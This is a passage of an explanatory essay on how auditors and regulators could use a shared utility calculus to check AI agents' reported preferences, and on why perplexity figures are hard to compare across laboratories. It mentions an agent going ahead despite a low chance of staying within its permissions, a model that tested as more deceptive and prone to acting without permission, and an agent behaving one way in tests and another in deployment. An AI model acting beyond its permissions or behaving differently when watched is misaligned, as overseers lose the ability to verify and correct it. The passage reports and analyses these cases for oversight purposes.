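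The calculus would also reveal some errors. Suppose the first company's records show that its agent went ahead after estimating only a 30% chance of staying within its permissions. Those records contradict the reported utility. An auditor can see this without running the agent, just as she can reject probabilities of 0.6 for both "even" and "odd" without rolling the die. But if the records contain only the agent's actions, she cannot tell whether the company misjudged the agent's goal or the agent misjudged the risk.

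This example needs more than the few rules researchers might currently agree on. Transitivity can detect a cycle in a company's claims about preferences, but comparing 0.6 with 0.4 also requires the independence axiom. The companies must also use the same two outcomes to set the zero and the unit, which are otherwise arbitrary.

Developers can detect some problems without such a calculus. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor, and a tendency to act without asking permission. OpenAI could compare the two models because it had tested both itself. A common calculus would be more valuable to a regulator who has to compare models from several companies. But the regulator could not use it to detect a false claim that is consistent with all the evidence. If an agent behaves in every test as though stopping had a utility of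 0.6, but behaves differently in deployment, the reported figure will pass every check.

Figures can also be hard to compare even when everyone accepts the mathematics behind them. OpenAI proposes to base its capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives a probability of 1/8 to each word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8, and lower values are better. The definition uses only ordinary probability, but the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.
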